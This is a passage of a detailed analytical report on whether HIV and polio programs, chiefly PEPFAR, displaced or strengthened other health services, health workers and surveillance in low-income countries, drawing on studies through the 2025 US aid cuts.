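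The 2025 cuts are strong evidence against the idea that donors set aside a fixed amount for health and will spend it on other health care if they don't spend it on AIDS. They are weaker evidence about what donors would have done in the 2000s without big AIDS programs. In 2025 donors were cutting nearly every kind of aid, and a government that wants to save money has no reason to move its AIDS budget to clinics. In 2004 aid was growing quickly, so a donor that decided against a big AIDS program might have been more willing to spend the money on general care.

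Recipient governments have replaced some of the money, but two cases in *Cuts to HIV and Malaria Funding in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda* (2026) suggest that they won't replace most of it soon. Nigeria's government appropriated $200 million in February 2025, about a third of the roughly $600 million that the United States cut that year, but an appropriation is only permission to spend. In Mozambique, where the United States had paid for 67% of the HIV budget, a new agreement provides for $1.8 billion in American support from 2026 to 2030. Even with that support and the projected growth in the government's own spending, the country's total health spending will be 17% lower in 2030 than in 2025.

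This fits Dieleman and Hanlon's finding that governments don't restore their budgets when aid falls, but can't confirm it. Mozambique is one of the poorest countries in the world, with debts nearly as large as its annual economic output, so its government might be unable to replace the money even if it hadn't cut its own spending when the aid arrived.

Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025) reports that charities and foundations were expected to lose about $2.5 billion, more than a fifth of their past funding, because the United States had often used them to deliver its aid. Statistical studies had found no sign that governments cut their budgets in response to aid delivered through such groups. If governments never made such cuts, they have none to reverse now that the aid has gone.

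### How large is the displacement?

Nearly all the estimates for aid that passes through governments find that it replaces some other health money. An earlier study by Farag and colleagues, cited by Batniji and Bendavid, put the loss at 14 cents per dollar of aid in low-income countries. Lu and colleagues' direct estimates were 43 and 46 cents, and Dieleman and Hanlon's was 62. None of these studies fully established cause and effect, so a reasonable range is about 15 to 60 cents, and some countries will fall outside it. The estimates above a dollar depend on a correction to a model that was already in doubt. They would also mean that health aid reduces total health spending, which is hard to believe as an average.

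The evidence on donors is more limited. It suggests that HIV aid slowed the growth of funding for some other causes, particularly family planning, and slightly reduced general health aid in countries with serious epidemics. There is no good estimate of how many cents other causes lost for each dollar of HIV aid.

So money for single diseases probably did increase total spending on health, though by less than the amount given. But the studies of recipient governments covered health aid of all kinds and couldn't show which services lost money, which is the crucial detail for crowding out. Suppose a donor gives a government $100 million for AIDS treatment and the government withdraws $45 million of its own money from health. General care loses nothing if that money comes from the government's own AIDS program, but if it comes from district hospitals and rural clinics, they lose $45 million even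 though the country is spending $55 million more on health. Lu and colleagues thought the clinics were more likely to lose money, because donors monitor their own programs and health ministries are seldom strong enough to defend the rest, but the quality of the public accounts was too poor for them to check.

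## Did HIV programs make other health care better or worse?

Researchers have compared deaths, vaccinations, births in health facilities and ordinary clinic visits in places with more and less HIV funding, because budget figures can't show whether other care got better or worse. Most of these studies are about PEPFAR, and their findings range from large benefits to small losses.

### Deaths and vaccinations in 157 countries

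The most favorable findings come from researchers at Boston University and KFF, an American health policy organization. *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026) compared 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 low- and middle-income countries that received little or none. It used difference-in-differences to estimate the program's average effect on death rates and vaccination coverage between 2004 and 2022.

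| Outcome | Level in PEPFAR countries, 2004 | Estimated effect, all 90 countries | Estimated effect, most intensive programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from all causes, per 1,000 people | 10.5 | −2.5 (23.4%) | −3.5 (28.0%) |
| Maternal deaths, per 100,000 live births | 410 | −119 (29.1%) | −156 (31.3%) |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 live births | 79 | −30 (38.0%) | −39 (40.3%) |
| Measles vaccination | 77.5% | +7.0 points | +7.8 points |
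| Diphtheria-pertussis-tetanus (DPT) vaccination | 78.0% | +8.9 points | +9.0 points |
| Hepatitis B vaccination | 79.1% | +6.4 points | +13.7 points |
| Newborns protected against tetanus | 75.7% | +5.0 points | +3.3 points |

The percentages in parentheses show each effect as a share of the 2004 level. The last column covers countries that drew up detailed annual plans with PEPFAR and generally received more money. The effects were larger in these countries, except for tetanus. An earlier brief, KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR’s Impact*, notes that nobody has separated the effects of the planning and the money.

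The researchers adjusted for differences between countries at the start, including income, HIV prevalence, life expectancy, school enrollment, and health spending by governments and other donors. Leaving out China and India made little difference. The researchers think the benefits may have come from PEPFAR's spending on health workers, laboratories and supply systems, but the comparison can't show how they arose.

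### How many of the deaths were from HIV?

All-cause mortality includes deaths from AIDS, so some of the 23.4% reduction is PEPFAR's intended result and not a spillover. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to separate the two, in which Bendavid and colleagues compared nine PEPFAR countries with 18 others in Africa between 2003 and 2008. Deaths from all causes fell by more than the estimated number of HIV deaths the program prevented, which would suggest a spillover, but the difference could have been due to chance.

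HIV caused a much smaller share of deaths among children. KFF cites estimates that it accounted for 5.1% of 4 million child deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2003 and 1.6% of 2.8 million in 2018. Annual child deaths from HIV therefore fell by roughly 160,000, about 13% of the total fall of 1.2 million. HIV also accounted for only 6.4% of the region's maternal deaths between 2003 and 2009. Even if PEPFAR had prevented them all, most of the estimated 29% reduction in maternal mortality would need another explanation.

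Treating parents for HIV may also save children who never had the virus, because a healthy mother can feed a sick child and take the child to a clinic. This would be a benefit outside the program's target, but it wouldn't mean that the clinic had improved.

### Were these countries catching up anyway?

The PEPFAR countries started with much worse health, so they had more room to improve. KFF's charts show that their child mortality fell from about 115 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to 79 in 2004, a drop of 36 before PEPFAR could have had any effect. In the comparison countries, it started at about 45 and fell by about 27 between 1990 and 2022, so the gap was already closing when PEPFAR began.

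This history makes the estimate for child mortality look too large. Child mortality in the PEPFAR countries fell from 79 in 2004 to about 40 in 2022, averaging roughly 60 over those years. If PEPFAR lowered it by an average of 30, it would have averaged about 90 without the program, which is higher than in 2004. The estimate therefore implies that without PEPFAR, child mortality would have stopped falling and started rising again, even though HIV caused only about one in twenty child deaths in the region with the worst epidemic.

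One problem is that the main model compares absolute changes in death rates, not percentage changes. Between 2000 and 2022, maternal mortality fell from about 460 to 210 deaths per 100,000 births in the PEPFAR countries and from about 110 to 60 in the others. If we assume that both groups would have had the same absolute drop without PEPFAR, the rate in the PEPFAR countries would have fallen only to about 410, so the program appears to have prevented about 200 deaths per 100,000 births. If we assume the same percentage drop instead, the rate would have fallen to about 250, and the program appears to have prevented about 40.

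Gaumer and colleagues, whose study covers 2004 to 2018 and shares several researchers with the 2026 update, also ran their models on logarithms, which compare percentage changes. The effects had the same direction and were still statistically significant. This is good evidence that PEPFAR countries improved faster, but it doesn't confirm the size of the headline figures.

The adjustments for starting conditions don't solve the problem either. In simplified form, the main model in the 2023 study is:

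**outcome = a + b × PEPFAR + c × after + d × (PEPFAR × after) + e × X**

Here "PEPFAR" is 1 for countries in the program and 0 for the rest, "after" is 1 from 2004 onward and 0 before, X is a country's characteristics in 2004, and d is the estimated effect of the program. Since X is the same in every year, the last term can raise or lower a country's whole trend line but can't change its slope. The model already accounts for the two groups' different starting levels through b, but the worry is that their slopes differ. With complete data, adding X would not change d at all. In practice it changed the estimated reduction in child mortality only from 26.9 to 27.4 deaths per 1,000. To account for catching up, the model would have to allow countries that were poorer or sicker in 2004 to improve at a different rate.

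Gaumer and colleagues checked whether the two groups had moved in parallel before 2004 and found no statistically significant difference. But countries vary so much that this check can easily miss a real difference. When they instead counted each country from the year its own PEPFAR money began, maternal mortality failed the check in every group of countries, and child mortality passed only in those with the most intensive planning or the most money per person. The 2026 update has less data from before the program to check, since its final model starts only in 2002.

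Comparing African countries should reduce the problem, because they started from more similar positions. Gaumer and colleagues cite three earlier studies of child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa, none of which found a significant effect of PEPFAR. One of them did find that the US malaria program had reduced child deaths, so its method could detect an effect. PEPFAR may still have saved some children from dying of causes other than HIV, but probably far fewer than a 38% reduction would imply.

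### What vaccination rates show

Vaccination is a cleaner test of spillovers because PEPFAR does not directly provide routine childhood vaccines and the figures don't include HIV deaths. As early as 2006, PEPFAR's guidance did let countries use its money to refer children with HIV for immunization, but those children are too few to explain a 7-percentage-point rise in measles vaccination coverage across 90 countries.

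The PEPFAR countries had room to catch up on vaccination too. In 2004, about 78% of their young children had received three doses of DPT vaccine, compared with about 90% in the other countries. The other countries therefore couldn't have gained much more than 10 points.

If PEPFAR's money produced the gains, countries that received more of it should generally have gained more. In the 2023 study, measles coverage rose by an estimated 7.0 points in the 30 countries with the most PEPFAR money per person, 5.1 points in the middle 30 and 8.5 points in the 30 with the least. The pattern for DPT was similar. Large HIV programs may have both helped and strained clinics, while small ones mostly helped. A simpler explanation is that something other than PEPFAR raised vaccination in all three groups.

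Other donors, most obviously Gavi, the vaccine alliance, may have produced some of the gains attributed to PEPFAR. KFF's models adjust for other donors' health spending in 2004 but not for its growth afterward. When KFF's researchers added other donors' spending in every year, the results no longer resembled those of the other models. The researchers suggest that this measure may be hard to separate from PEPFAR's own spending, which is possible. But the results would also change if other donors had produced some of the gains.

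Gaumer and colleagues also looked at anemia among women of childbearing age, which depends on diet and general care as well as on treatment for particular diseases. They found no significant effect across the 90 countries, but in those with the most PEPFAR money per person, the share of women with anemia was about 2 percentage points lower than expected.

Two studies of sub-Saharan Africa reached different conclusions about vaccination. Cohen and colleagues (cited by Gaumer and colleagues) examined 46 countries from 1995 to 2010 and found that three of four vaccination measures were better where PEPFAR was present. *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery* (Grépin, 2012) covered 2003 to 2010 and found that HIV aid had crowded out childhood immunization in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per person. It also found that some maternal services,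 such as blood tests during pregnancy, may have benefited.

### Inside Uganda

Districts within one country share a government, an economy and a national vaccination program, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. *Did PEPFAR investments result in health system strengthening?* (Luboga, Stover and colleagues, 2016) compared districts in Uganda using monthly reports from mid-2005 to mid-2011, which teams collected from all 112 district health offices. It measured PEPFAR's investment in each district by the number of patients on HIV drugs the program supported. Districts in the lowest third had at most 191 such patients, and those in the highest third had 1,437 to 49,594.

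After adjusting for sanitation, schooling and HIV prevalence, researchers found about 5% fewer births in health facilities in the high-investment districts than in the low-investment ones. They also found 11% fewer outpatient visits by children under five, 22% fewer tuberculosis tests, and 6% fewer third doses of DPT vaccine for each recorded birth. The number of malaria tests was about the same. Recorded maternal deaths were 13% lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

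A drop in children's visits could mean that fewer children were sick. To test this, the team added regional figures for child deaths and underweight children to the model, and the result hardly changed. They concluded that PEPFAR had not strengthened Uganda's health system, and described the losses as small.

National surveys also show little sign of a large fall in maternal deaths. Uganda's maternal mortality was 505 per 100,000 births in the 2000 survey, 435 in 2006 and 438 in 2011. Each figure covers the seven years before the survey, so all of the improvement came before PEPFAR had spent much there. Infant mortality fell sharply, from 76 per 1,000 in 2006 to 54 in 2011, but Luboga and colleagues note that it was falling in low-income countries generally.

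District health officers were much more positive. In *District Health Officer Perceptions of PEPFAR's Influence on the Health System*, Lohman, Hagopian and colleagues (2016) interviewed officers or their stand-ins in the same 112 districts and asked how PEPFAR had affected seven parts of the health system other than HIV care, such as planning and medical supplies. About 79% of their ratings were positive and 8% were negative. The officers mentioned visible benefits, including computers, vehicles, microscopes and training courses, but these don't necessarily lead clinics to treat more children.

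The officers were least positive about PEPFAR's effect on raising money for other health work. Only 46% thought it had improved their ability to do this, and 22% thought it had made it worse. One officer said that all the HIV activity made people think the health department was rich, so central and local government found it hard to allocate more. But ten officers reported that HIV money let them spend their own funds on other health problems. So PEPFAR probably reduced the money for general care in some Ugandan districts and increased it in others.

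PEPFAR funded both Ugandan studies. A funder's interest in good results might be a reason to doubt positive findings, but not disappointing ones. The Global Fund, which also finances HIV programs, helped fund the more favorable study by Gaumer and colleagues.

### The epidemic was also affecting clinics

Districts with many HIV patients usually have bad epidemics, which strain clinics with or without PEPFAR. If PEPFAR kept that strain from getting worse, a district's other services could stay the same or even decline slightly and still be better than they would have been without the program.

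Suppose an untreated HIV epidemic would have cut births in a district's health facilities from 1,000 a year to 800. An HIV program prevents that loss but takes up midwives' time, which reduces facility births by 50, to 950. A neighboring district with very little HIV and no program still has 1,000. Comparing the two districts would suggest that the program reduced facility births by 5%, but the first district had 150 more than it would have had without the program.

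Luboga and colleagues credit PEPFAR with "keeping the HIV epidemic from overwhelming the health care system", but they didn't measure that effect. They tried to adjust for the epidemic, but had HIV prevalence figures only for ten large regions. Two districts in the same region could have very different epidemics but the same prevalence figure in the model. Any damage that HIV itself did to services could then be mistaken for damage from PEPFAR, so the 5% figure is weak evidence that the program did harm.

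The same argument doesn't prove that PEPFAR helped. To show that, researchers would need to know how fast services were deteriorating in the places with the worst epidemics before treatment became widely available, and whether the decline stopped afterward.

### Comparing individual clinics

Comparing clinics that offer HIV care with clinics that don't can show the effects on other care more directly. In Rwanda, Shepard and colleagues matched 25 rural health centers that had started HIV services between 2002 and 2006 with 25 that had none. The centers with HIV services improved more on seven of nine other services. Only the difference in BCG vaccination, which protects children against tuberculosis, was close to statistically significant.

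In *Does HIV/AIDS Funding Undermine Health Systems?*, Fan, Silverman and Glassman (2012) objected that nobody had explained why those 25 centers received HIV money. Officials might have picked centers with better managers or doctors, which would probably have improved faster anyway. Shepard and colleagues had matched the centers only on ownership, whether they received performance payments, and district income. Their study makes it unlikely that HIV services caused a collapse in other care at these centers, but with only 25 centers in each group, it could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

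In a larger study, *The effect of facility-based antiretroviral therapy programs on outpatient services*, Wollum, Dansereau and colleagues (2017) examined 321 health facilities in Kenya and Uganda from 2007 to 2012. They found no statistically significant relationship overall between offering HIV treatment and the growth of other outpatient visits. They call this encouraging, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule out a large effect in either direction. For Kenya, the 95% confidence interval ran from 56 percentage points slower growth per year at facilities offering HIV treatment to 70 points faster, and the interval for Uganda was even wider.

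Ugandan hospitals were the exception. Before any adjustment, outpatient visits grew by 4.5% a year at hospitals that offered HIV treatment and by 16.5% at those that didn't. After adjustment, the gap was larger and statistically significant. However, the hospitals without HIV treatment were much smaller, and 91% of them were private, compared with 45% of those with it. A small private hospital can double its visits more easily than a crowded public one. In Kenya, before adjustment, visits grew faster at hospitals that offered HIV treatment (10.3% a year) than at the others (4.1%).

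The study also had to leave out the year a facility began HIV treatment, because it measured percentage growth in HIV visits, which can't be calculated from zero. Other services are probably most likely to suffer in that first year, when staff are learning new procedures and many patients are arriving.

### How country and district studies can disagree

Differences in the years covered do not seem to explain why the country and district studies disagree. PEPFAR began as an emergency program that mostly worked around governments, and Congress explicitly added strengthening health systems to its tasks only in 2008. If timing explained the disagreement, one might expect losses at first and gains later. Kates and colleagues instead found the largest gains between 2004 and 2008, which account for more than half of the total estimated effect on child mortality and on measles vaccination. In the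 most recent period, from 2019 to 2022, the program added almost nothing to vaccination coverage.

A better explanation is that the two kinds of study measure different effects. If PEPFAR improves a country's national system for delivering medical supplies, every district benefits. A comparison of districts misses this benefit because it measures only the differences between them, but a comparison of countries includes it. Suppose better supplies raise vaccination rates by 6 points everywhere, but nurses in the districts with the most HIV patients are so busy that rates there lose 3 of those points. The district study would correctly find a 3-point loss from HIV programs, and the country study would correctly find a gain of between 3 and 6 points.

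Patients can also switch clinics. Wollum and colleagues cite a Ugandan study in which facilities with PEPFAR funding delivered more babies, while Luboga and colleagues found fewer facility births in the districts with the most PEPFAR patients. If a renovated clinic attracts mothers who would otherwise have given birth at the next village's clinic, it delivers more babies but the district's total stays the same.

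Record-keeping may also explain some of the difference. Luboga and colleagues left out measles vaccination because routine district reports missed many doses given in outreach campaigns. They also found that the share of facilities keeping separate medical records for HIV patients rose from 52% in 2005 to 79% in 2011. If HIV clinics entered some tuberculosis tests only in their own records, part of the 22% shortfall would be tests that were done but not counted.

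The country estimates could still be wrong. Comparing whole countries picks up any national benefits from PEPFAR, but also the effects of vaccine donors, economic growth and the end of wars. The district studies avoid most of those problems but miss anything PEPFAR did nationally. The evidence is consistent with a small national benefit combined with losses in some places, but also with no national benefit.

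### What happened when support was withdrawn

When HIV programs shrink, other health services should improve if the programs were holding them back and get worse if the programs were supporting them. PEPFAR shifted money between areas within Kenya and Uganda in 2015 and 2016. Preliminary results from the research project MEASURE Evaluation suggest that this didn't immediately change the direction of trends in HIV care or in the other care it tracked, which included pregnancy checkups and care for malaria and tuberculosis. In Uganda, the changes ended support for about 730 facilities. *Impact of the PEPFAR geographic pivot on HIV & non‐HIV health services* found that these facilities were more likely to report layoffs and less frequent supervision than those that kept their support.

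The cuts of 2025 were much more sudden. *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa* (Colliver 2026) reports that in the first five weeks, HIV clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania had 59% fewer new patients than in the same period of 2024. This shows how quickly a targeted program's own work can shrink, but the figures cover only HIV care. Counts of vaccinations and births from the same weeks would be a much better test of spillovers than most of the studies from the 2000s.

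### Which services gained and which lost

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the care of pregnant women. In addition to Grépin's finding on prenatal blood tests, a study of 257 facilities in eight African countries, cited by Gaumer and colleagues, found that women without HIV were more likely to give birth in a health facility in areas with more HIV services. Wollum and colleagues report that family planning and pregnancy checkups in Zambia increased as HIV treatment expanded. A benefit is plausible because HIV programs for mothers rely on ordinary maternity care, and a nurse who takes blood for an HIV test can also check for syphilis or anemia at the same visit. But the Ugandan district results suggest the opposite for births.

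Several of the more detailed studies found that childhood vaccination did worse. In Zambia, it grew more slowly at facilities that offered HIV treatment. Luboga and colleagues cite a Tanzanian study that found fewer DPT vaccinations at clinics with many HIV patients. Parents may have stayed away because they didn't want to be seen at a place known for treating AIDS. HIV programs also need good maternity care more than they need a well-run vaccination service, though both depend on the same nurses. Vaccination could continue much as before where there were enough nurses, and Grépin found the clearest losses in the countries with the fewest.

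## What happened to health workers, laboratories and surveillance?

A disease program that hires nurses from public clinics can leave other patients worse off, unless someone also pays for more nurses. Malawi and Zambia are a useful comparison because these neighboring countries were both very short of health workers and received large sums for HIV in the mid-2000s, but used the money differently.

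### Hiring in Malawi and Zambia

*Health workforce responses to global health initiatives funding* (Brugha, Kadzandira and colleagues, 2010) draws on records from 52 health facilities in Malawi and 39 in Zambia. Most of Malawi's new HIV money came from the Global Fund. Zambia also had large Global Fund grants, but PEPFAR allocated it $571 million between 2004 and 2007, compared with about $65 million for Malawi. Some of Zambia's PEPFAR money went to nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) that hired their own staff.

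The Malawian facilities increased their staff by 33%, from 2,210 in 2006 to 2,941 in 2008. Nearly three quarters of the increase came from community health workers and HIV counselors, who have much less training than nurses. Clinical staff, meaning doctors, nurses and clinical officers, increased by 10%. In the 27 Zambian facilities with usable staff records, total staff grew by only 4% between 2004 and 2007, and clinical staff fell from 559 to 553. Over those years the number of patients on HIV drugs in the Zambian facilities roughly quadrupled.

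At the typical rural facility in Zambia, ordinary outpatient visits per clinical worker rose from 4,397 to 5,439 a year, while the urban figure stayed at about 1,300.

Several people told Brugha and colleagues that NGOs with PEPFAR money were luring staff away from the government with better salaries. The researchers could not confirm this or count how many people had moved. They also cite a report that NGOs already paid 23% to 46% more than the government before the big HIV programs arrived. PEPFAR may therefore have worsened a loss of government staff that had already begun.

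Zambia's donors spent heavily on training. One Global Fund grant included courses for 5,264 health professionals, and PEPFAR's partners reported training more than 15,000 health workers in 2006. But a course in HIV care gives an existing nurse a new skill and more work without increasing the number of nurses. Hanefeld and Musheke (2009), in *What impact do Global Health Initiatives have on human resources for antiretroviral treatment*, interviewed more than 90 policymakers and health managers in Zambia and found that the global programs provided no significant funding for additional staff.

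Malawi took a different route, partly because its donors were worried about crowding out. In 2004 the country had 266 doctors for about 12 million people. *Medicines without Doctors* recounts that the head of the United Nations AIDS program and the top official of Britain's aid ministry visited together that year and concluded that HIV treatment would undermine the health system unless the number of health workers rose dramatically. The Global Fund then let Malawi redirect its main HIV grant to a national staffing program, which topped up salaries, doubled the number of trainee nurses and tripled the number of trainee doctors. Malawi had promised to limit the government's wage bill, so it also had to reach a special agreement with the International Monetary Fund.

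Malawi in effect turned a targeted grant into a diagonal program, but the results were uneven. Of the 140 additional clinical workers, 127 went to facilities that offered HIV treatment. Rural health centers gained hundreds of community workers but lost 22 of their 221 nurses.

The comparison can't prove that PEPFAR held back hiring in Zambia, because the Zambian facilities came from only three districts, one of them rural, and the two countries' records cover different years. But it does make it fairly clear that HIV money can increase the general workforce if a government is allowed to spend it on salaries and basic training, and that offering many short courses can't replace that spending.

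### Polio workers and routine vaccination

The campaign to eradicate polio is a much larger example of a targeted program with its own workforce. It began in 1988 and has cost more than $18 billion, according to *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa* (Amzat, Razum and Kanmodi, 2023). It mainly sends vaccinators from house to house, several times a year in the worst-affected places.

*Contribution of Global Polio Eradication Initiative–Funded Personnel to the Strengthening of Routine Immunization Programs* reports that the polio campaign paid for 27,943 staff in ten countries in 2012. In a survey, 467 of them estimated that they spent 46% of their time on polio and 22% on routine immunization, with most of the rest going to measles, new vaccines and the health of mothers and children. If these estimates are accurate, polio donors were paying for a lot of general health work. However, Nsubuga, Masiira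 and colleagues (2018) warn that polio-funded staff have a reason to show that they helped other programs.

Researchers who observed polio workers on the job were less positive. Closser, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care*, combined statistics with six-week case studies of eight districts in seven countries. According to the study's web supplement (2012), polio surveillance officers in Nepal, Nigeria and India had some official duties in routine immunization, but most of those the researchers observed concentrated on polio. The supplement also reports that WHO hired qualified government staff in some of these countries in the campaign's early years, which probably weakened already overstretched programs.

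For the statistical part, the team asked whether vaccination and maternity care improved faster or slower where there were more polio campaigns. In simplified form, their model was:

**coverage at the end of a period = f(coverage at the start, years since the first campaign, campaigns per year, other conditions)**

The other conditions included income, schooling, political violence and health spending. Across countries, coverage with three doses of DPT vaccine rose after polio campaigns began. But it was already rising before then, and most countries launched their campaigns at around the same time, so other changes in the late 1990s could also explain the rise.

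The results within countries were no clearer. In Nepal, DPT coverage improved faster in regions with more campaigns, up to about two a year, and further campaigns made no difference. In Nigeria, coverage improved least in the areas with the most campaigns, but those areas already had the weakest health services, which is why polio had survived there. Of the team's 75 analyses for Pakistan, 18 were statistically significant, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance, but some pointed to benefits and others to harm, with no pattern.

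Closser and colleagues found no compelling evidence that polio eradication had a widespread effect on other health services, in either direction. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, a major funder of polio eradication, commissioned the study. There may still have been real effects in particular places. In the case studies, polio campaigns interrupted other services and annoyed the public mainly in districts with many campaigns. One district in Karachi had 11 campaigns in 2011, while the Rwandan district had one.

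The clearest benefit was in surveillance. To find polio, health workers report every child who suddenly develops limp, weak limbs, and officers regularly visit clinics to check for missed cases. In the case studies from Rwanda, India, Angola, Nepal and Ethiopia, this system also supported surveillance for other diseases that vaccines can prevent, such as measles. None of the eight districts used it for malaria, cholera or anything else outside vaccination, although officers already visiting some of the most remote clinics in the world could have asked about cholera too.

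Vaccinators had also mapped slums, nomadic groups and other communities that no health service had reached before. Use of this information to provide other care varied widely between districts, according to a passage of the paper that appears in The Communication Initiative's summary.

### How Nigeria used its polio center against Ebola

The best-known case of polio infrastructure helping against another disease began with one airline passenger. In October 2012, Nigeria had opened a national polio emergency operations center, which put one manager in charge of staff from the government and its foreign partners and tracked each team's progress on electronic dashboards.

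On July 20, 2014, a man who had caught Ebola in Liberia landed in Lagos, a city of 21 million people, and went straight to a private hospital (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, 2014). He denied any exposure to the virus, and his doctors first treated him for malaria. When that failed, they isolated him, and a university laboratory in the city found Ebola in his blood. He had potentially exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital.

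On July 23 the federal health ministry and the Lagos State government opened an Ebola center modeled on the polio center. The polio center's deputy manager ran it and brought several colleagues. A senior Lagos health official became the deputy, which gave the center access to the state's money and staff. The center had six teams, including one for tracing contacts, one for treating patients and one for screening travelers. After each meeting, staff recorded every task, the person responsible and the deadline.

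The contact tracers had to visit each exposed person every day for 21 days to take their temperature and look for symptoms. Lagos deployed more than 150 tracers. *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus Disease* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) explains that tracers sent in their results by mobile phone, using a system based on one that had tracked polio vaccination teams in northern Nigeria. Most of the surveillance team's technical staff came from polio surveillance. WHO brought in 25 polio workers from other states, and polio logisticians managed the vehicles and fuel.

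One infected contact secretly flew to the city of Port Harcourt on August 1 and started a second cluster. The center extended its work there. In all, Nigeria had 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths. Vaz and colleagues count 892 contacts, of whom the tracers lost only one. On October 20, WHO declared the country free of Ebola.

Vaz and colleagues, most of whom worked for WHO, think it would have been difficult to stop the outbreak so quickly without the polio program. They seem right about the contact tracing, which needed many organized people within days. But Nigeria had other advantages. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* also credits the quick diagnosis of the first patient, the leadership of the Lagos State government, and support from private companies and foreign partners. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had also taken part in mass polio campaigns,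 yet the virus spread there for weeks before anyone identified it, so a polio program was not enough on its own.

The polio program did not help with some of the worst problems. Money reached the Ebola center slowly, and an isolation ward opened late because few Nigerian health workers were willing to staff it. They hadn't been trained to treat Ebola patients, and they knew how many colleagues in neighboring countries had caught the disease.

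Lending the staff doesn't seem to have harmed polio work much. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* reports that wild polio cases in Nigeria fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015, although it turned out in 2016 that some transmission had gone undetected. Nigeria used the polio centers against other outbreaks until 2019. After Africa was certified free of wild polio in 2020, the centers' future came into question because they had lost their original purpose.

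### HIV laboratories and COVID-19

HIV laboratories were useful against COVID-19 because many of their automated machines could also detect the coronavirus, given a different test kit. Technicians use these machines to measure how much of HIV's genetic material is in a patient's blood, which shows whether treatment is working. In 2020 South Africa and several other African countries ran coronavirus tests on machines they had installed for HIV and tuberculosis.

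These countries got a testing network without having to build one, along with technicians who already knew the equipment. Unlike software, a machine has limited capacity, so every hour of coronavirus testing took an hour away from testing HIV patients. Shared laboratories are therefore most valuable to other programs when they have spare capacity, which a donor trying to cut costs may see as waste.

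### Are these programs parallel systems?

Critics say that targeted programs build their own systems of staff, supplies and records alongside the ones a health ministry already has. Amzat and colleagues make this complaint about polio philanthropy. Rahi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2021) give a detailed example in *India can consider integration of three eliminable disease control programmes on malaria*, which also covers two other parasitic diseases. India sprays houses with insecticide against both malaria and kala-azar, a disease spread by sandflies, but runs the two operations independently. The same village health workers look for all three diseases but attend separate training and fill in separate forms for each. More than 200 districts have at least two of the diseases.

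The criticism fits polio surveillance fairly well. In most of the countries that Closser and colleagues studied, WHO staff largely managed polio surveillance at the national level, alongside government surveillance systems that ranged from excellent to defunct. Even where polio surveillance also covered measles, the two diseases often had different staff and procedures. Rwanda was the exception, because its government added polio to a surveillance system that already worked.

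Zambia's NGOs were also a parallel system in that they were separate employers competing for the same nurses. Malawi mostly avoided this competition by funding the government's own staffing plan.

The criticism is weaker for Nigeria. The polio center had a separate purpose and separate staff, but the government led it and could reassign its people overnight. Being separate may even have helped, because a polio officer from a state without Ebola can go to Lagos for three months and leave most patients unaffected, while a nurse who runs a village clinic would have to close it. If so, there is a tradeoff between using specialists for general work every day, as Closser and colleagues wanted, and keeping them free for emergencies, though the need for emergency staff doesn't justify duplicate spraying teams.

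### The aid freeze of January 2025

On January 20, 2025, the United States paused its foreign aid, and four days later it ordered PEPFAR's partners to stop work. This was a harsh test of whether what PEPFAR had paid for could last without it, but an incomplete one, because the United States didn't withdraw completely. A waiver in February allowed treatment and some other HIV services to resume, and a court order let programs funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) restart. Most programs funded by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the government later abolished, never restarted.

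*The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze on HIV Service Delivery* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) compared PEPFAR's records from 31,628 facilities and community sites for US fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which end in September.

| PEPFAR-supported service or staff | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment (July–September) | −1% |
| Tests of the amount of virus in patients' blood | −10% |
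| HIV tests | −18% |
| People starting treatment | −24% |
| New HIV diagnoses | −25% |
| People starting drugs to prevent infection | −33% |
| Health workers serving patients directly | −24% |
| Ancillary workers (included in the line above) | −34% |

The ancillary workers were mostly community staff, such as case managers and social workers who visit patients outside the clinic. PEPFAR lost 69,602 of them. The recorded number of clinical staff rose by 12%, but Honermann and colleagues attribute this largely to officials moving people from one job category to another. The true loss of staff was probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because the comparison leaves out nearly 20,000 people whose exact jobs were missing from the 2024 records.

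Treatment held up much better than anything else. One explanation is that patients had stocks of pills at home. In the last three months of 2024, half of PEPFAR's patients were getting six months of medicine at a time, and another 36% were getting three to five months. This would have helped them through the worst of the disruption in February and March. But the last of those pills would have run out by the end of June, and treatment numbers were still steady between July and September, so clinics must have been giving out refills. Honermann and colleagues expect treatment numbers to fall later, because people who don't get tested don't start treatment.

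Data from clinics help explain why treatment was so resilient. In *Effects of global HIV funding shifts on donor-supported staffing and HIV service delivery*, Kachingwe, Shumba and colleagues followed 24 public clinics in four South African districts until December 2025. The United States had provided only 17% of the money for South Africa's HIV program. Government nurses gave most of the treatment, while staff employed by American-funded partners did much of the outreach, counseling and tracing of patients who had stopped coming. After these staff left, the number of people on treatment remained largely stable, but HIV testing and condom distribution fell sharply before partly recovering.

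Treatment in those South African clinics continued after PEPFAR withdrew because PEPFAR had never been its main provider. This is weak evidence of what would happen in countries where PEPFAR also paid for the nurses and drugs.

Preparation and luck also made a difference. Saito, Farahani and colleagues tracked HIV services, including the prevention of transmission from mothers to babies, at 165 CDC-funded facilities in four countries (*Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention*, 2025). In Zambia, weekly HIV tests fell by 30% during the stoppage and were 35% below their old level after work resumed. In South Sudan, one of the poorest countries in the world, weekly tests hardly changed. The clinics there had stockpiled supplies in case an election led to unrest, and they didn't depend on USAID programs to send them patients.

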